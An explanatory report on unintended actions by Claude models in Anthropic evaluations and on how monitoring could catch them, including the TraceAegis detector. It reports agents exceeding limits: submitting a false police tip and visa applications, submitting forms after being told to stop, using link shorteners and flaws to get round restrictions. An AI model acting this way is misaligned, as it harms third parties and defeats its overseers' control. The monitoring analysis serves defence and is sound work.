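Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times because a language model does the same task slightly differently each time, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's report on its models' unintended actions. Repeated runs help measure the model's average performance and bring out rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 runs (an invented rate), 100 runs have about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and 3,000 runs have a 95% chance.

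When a test is large enough to reveal rare misbehaviour and runs on the live internet, that misbehaviour can affect real websites. AI companies have accepted this risk partly because searches for obscure information are hard to imitate offline, and partly because they need to test on the live web to compare their results with those of other models.

### Four kinds of unintended action

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts the cases into four kinds. The models and examples below come from Park's summary.

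| Kind of action | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server through a software flaw | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 | A scientific calculation on a university's server |
| Submitting a sensitive form | Claude Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | The Philadelphia tip |
| Reaching data behind an access token or a fee | Claude Mythos 5 | Data from a local government's map site |
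| Using link shorteners to get around limits in the model's web tool | Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5 and others | Requests through a free shortening service |

Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal. It considered these cases much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed over the summer, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

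Besides the police tip, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to press reports collected in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page.

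### What Claude sent to the police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Haiku 4.5 had to make up and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask the public for information about unsolved killings.

Novaknown, a small news site with an unusually detailed timeline, reports that Claude submitted the tip at about 11:30 p.m. Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and added a real street name from the case page. It asked the police to get in touch if the information was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank.

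According to Novaknown, Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or submitting "anything destructive". No rule clearly covered ordinary forms, so Claude had to decide whether a false sighting was destructive. Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task. That may be true, but the police received a first-person statement that wasn't marked as an example.

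The tip went into the department's records, and the notification email went to spam. No officer read the tip, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it. If it had reached the center, detectives could have lost time looking for a witness who did not exist.

### The 81-day delay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Anthropic starts to review old test transcripts, the records of what its models did in each run |
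| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins during cybersecurity tests |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth break-in and a much larger search of its transcripts |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip, ends the test and adds a validation step for future tests |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 8 October | After a meeting with Anthropic, officers find the tip in their records and the email in spam |
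| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* also gives 7 October as the date of the notification. The police therefore did not know about the tip for 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days.

Three records of the tip existed throughout: Anthropic's transcript, the entry in the department's tip records and the email in the spam folder. More logging would not have shortened the delay, because nobody was looking at these records. Anthropic first reviewed cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access, then tests that were meant to be online, and finally lower-risk tasks such as this one. This order was reasonable, since the cybersecurity tests had produced the worst incidents.

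Anthropic already knew enough on 28 September to end the test, so the last nine days of the delay had nothing to do with detection. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete, but the name of the website and the date of the run would probably have let officers find the entry on 28 September. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

### Signals based on the user's absence

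None of the signals that work for an employee's mailbox assistant could have distinguished this run from the harmless ones around it.

| Signal | The run that sent the tip | A harmless run in the same test | Could it have flagged the tip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Late on a Saturday evening | Possibly any hour | Only along with many harmless runs |
| Open user session | None | None | No |
| Human keyboard or mouse input | None | None | No |
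| Regular interval | Started by software | Started by software | No |

Every run, harmful or not, lacks both a session and human input, so the absence of either has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. An alert triggered by either absence would have gone off throughout the test.

An off-hours rule would have flagged this run, at 11:30 p.m. on a Saturday, but it could have flagged most of the others too. If the runs were spread evenly over the week, about 70% of them fell outside a 50-hour working week. A baseline built from the test's own past hours would not have helped either, because a test that runs around the clock falls under Anderson's limit. If an engineer started the runs in batches, the hour would show only when the engineer started them.

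A regular interval would have confirmed that software was producing the activity, which Anthropic already knew.

The police had even less evidence than the State Department, which received 20 applications and could compare them. Human witnesses can write at any hour, and some will not give their names, so neither an odd hour nor a missing name would show that a tip came from an agent. A test for regular timing needs a series of events, and an agent that moves between random websites may visit each one only once.

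### Destination, type of action and departure from the task

The tip was unusual because it went to the police and involved submitting a form. Agents mostly read web pages without changing them. Submitting a form sends information to another person or organisation, and the sender may be unable to take it back.

An alert on every submission would still be too broad, since entering a query in a search box also submits a form. Suppose one run in a test of 10,000 sends a false report to the police. These figures, like the others, are invented.

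| Rule | Alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| No user session | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Agent submits any form | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Agent submits written statements to a site the company does not control | 50 | 2% |
| The same, but only to police and other public authorities | 3 | 33% |

Each rule catches the false report, and the last two produce lists short enough for someone to check in a day. The narrowest rule has the fewest false positives, but it would miss a made-up complaint to a hospital or a newspaper. It also has to recognise which sites belong to public authorities. The Philadelphia site has a .com address, so a rule that looked only for the .gov addresses of US government sites would have caught the visa applications but missed the tip.

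Some evidence suggests that the destination of an agent's traffic is a practical signal. According to Park, Anthropic first noticed the use of link shorteners internally, but the operator of one such service, da.gd, also reported it. The operator could see only the traffic that arrived, not Claude's instructions or user sessions.

Departure from the task is a good signal when the task is specific. If an agent told to stop before the final step submits the form, it has clearly departed from its task, and a program can check for that without understanding the form. The comparison is much harder for the Philadelphia run, because Claude was supposed to invent tasks and perform them, and filling in a form on the page arguably counts. A monitor that compared the tip with the instructions might not have flagged it.

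Anthropic describes most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Another possible signal is therefore a blocked attempt followed by a new route to the same goal. This signal would suit the cases involving fees, tokens and limits on the web tool, but it would probably have missed the tip, because no restriction seems to have blocked Claude.

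Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test instructions had stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. Such instructions would also help with detection, because a monitor needs a clear statement of the task to detect departures from it. But Anthropic points out that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it does not rely on clear instructions alone.

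### TraceAegis

A monitor can also learn from past runs what an agent's task normally involves. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without using the time of day or the user's session. The system reads the log of a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records each call's input, output and position in the sequence. It does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

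One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. TraceAegis handles it as follows:

1. It collects runs that are known to be normal and works out which tools have to come first. The agent always looks up the symptoms before it consults a department, but it can consult two departments in either order.
2. It splits each run into short units. A run for a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry.
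3. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. For a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit follows a sequence it has seen before. An agent that consults a department before looking up the symptoms fails here.
5. If the sequence is familiar, TraceAegis checks the conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even though the order of the calls is normal.

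#### Scores

The researchers built a dataset from two agents, the hospital agent and one that submits purchasing requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs had an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the rest had a familiar sequence in which something did not fit. The researchers then compared five language models working alone with the same models working inside TraceAegis. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best and Gemma-3-27B was the weakest.

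| Agent and model | Abnormal runs found: alone | With TraceAegis | Alerts that were correct: alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Hospital, Gemma-3-27B | 76.0% | 93.3% | 59.2% | 72.2% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 34.7% | 71.3% | 98.1% | 76.7% |

TraceAegis found more of the abnormal runs in every comparison, but for the purchasing agent, the share of its alerts that were correct fell with four of the five models.

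On the hospital agent, the largest gain was in detecting familiar sequences with something wrong in them. DeepSeek-V3 found 148 of 150, up from 113. These cases are the most like the police tip, in which each step was ordinary but the content was false. Splitting runs into units also helped. Without that step, the accuracy of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 94.7% to 42.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

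Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to search software for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The company's testers tampered with the agent's work, for example by making it write its report before it had finished checking the code. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such changes (94.3%). This figure does not measure false positives.

#### Limits

The dataset makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in practice. The published scores imply that about half of the runs in the hospital test were abnormal, and that DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal ones. If only 1 in 1,000 runs were abnormal, fewer than 3% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates. Unlike an alert on missing sessions, TraceAegis would not become less reliable just because agents did more work at night.

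TraceAegis also needs a stable routine to learn from. The hospital agent has one, but Haiku 4.5 was visiting random websites and inventing a new task for each. Opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it would soon become a familiar sequence, so the tip would pass the first check. It would fail the second only if TraceAegis had learned a rule about where Claude may submit statements. Past runs on random sites might not produce such a rule, though a person could write it in a sentence.

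If a bad run got into the normal set of learning data, its sequence would also stay acceptable until somebody rebuilt the profile, because TraceAegis never discards a relationship between tools that it has recorded, even once. The IDES system of the 1980s, by contrast, gradually phased out old behaviour.

### Time to notice

Anthropic's search of its old transcripts shows how hard it is to find misbehaviour afterwards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found that it included a break-in from January.

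The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe.

An internet address is a strong signal in a test that should be offline, but every transcript of a web browsing test contains one, so there it has the same weakness as a missing user session. The second stage also had to be very accurate. If it had wrongly flagged 3.3% of the transcripts it checked, as TraceAegis did in its best hospital test, people would have had to check about 300,000 harmless transcripts.

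Anthropic reported this search on 9 September and found the tip 19 days later. A search for serious break-ins could easily miss one false statement on a form, even if it included the transcript.

### Time to stop

Anthropic ended the test the same day it noticed the tip. If a company could stop any of its jobs within 30 seconds of a halt order (an invented figure), those 30 seconds would not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do about it.

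For an agent that keeps repeating a harmful action, the total number of actions is roughly

actions = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

An agent that takes one action a minute takes 103,680 actions in 72 days, and at most one more if it needs 30 seconds to halt. A faster halt would have made almost no difference in a case like Philadelphia's. Halting speed matters more when someone notices the problem at once, as Summer Yue did when her agent was deleting her email. At two deletions a second, an agent that took 30 seconds to halt would have deleted 60 more messages.

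Automatic halt orders would remove the delay while a person decides, but a false positive could then interrupt a job that had been running for days, rather than just take up a few minutes of an analyst's time. Pausing one run, or only the action in question, would be less disruptive than stopping everything.

The formula doesn't help with a single submission, because the harm is done before anyone can give an order, so a check has to come before the action. Anthropic had built a check of this kind by the end of August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. The classifier checks for models that aggressively probe or try to leave a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

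That classifier would probably have let the tip through even if it had been running in July, since Claude was supposed to be online and was not trying to escape. With a different trigger, the same design could hold any written statement addressed to a site outside the test until a person or a second program approved it. The company could also refuse all such submissions and lose little, because people running a test, unlike the owner of a mailbox assistant, don't need the form to arrive.

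### Suspending live internet access

As a broader measure, Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has checked their security and monitoring (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A model in an offline test can still write a false tip, but the tip can't reach the police, even if nobody finds the transcript for a long time. In the meantime, Anthropic must either skip realistic tests of web searching or run them on stored copies of websites, which makes its results harder to compare with other companies'.

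The suspension applies to evaluations. Anthropic also found sensitive form submissions and attempts to reach restricted data in its staff's everyday use of Claude, where agents often need the internet to do their work. The company is extending its transcript review to this everyday use and to training environments with internet access.
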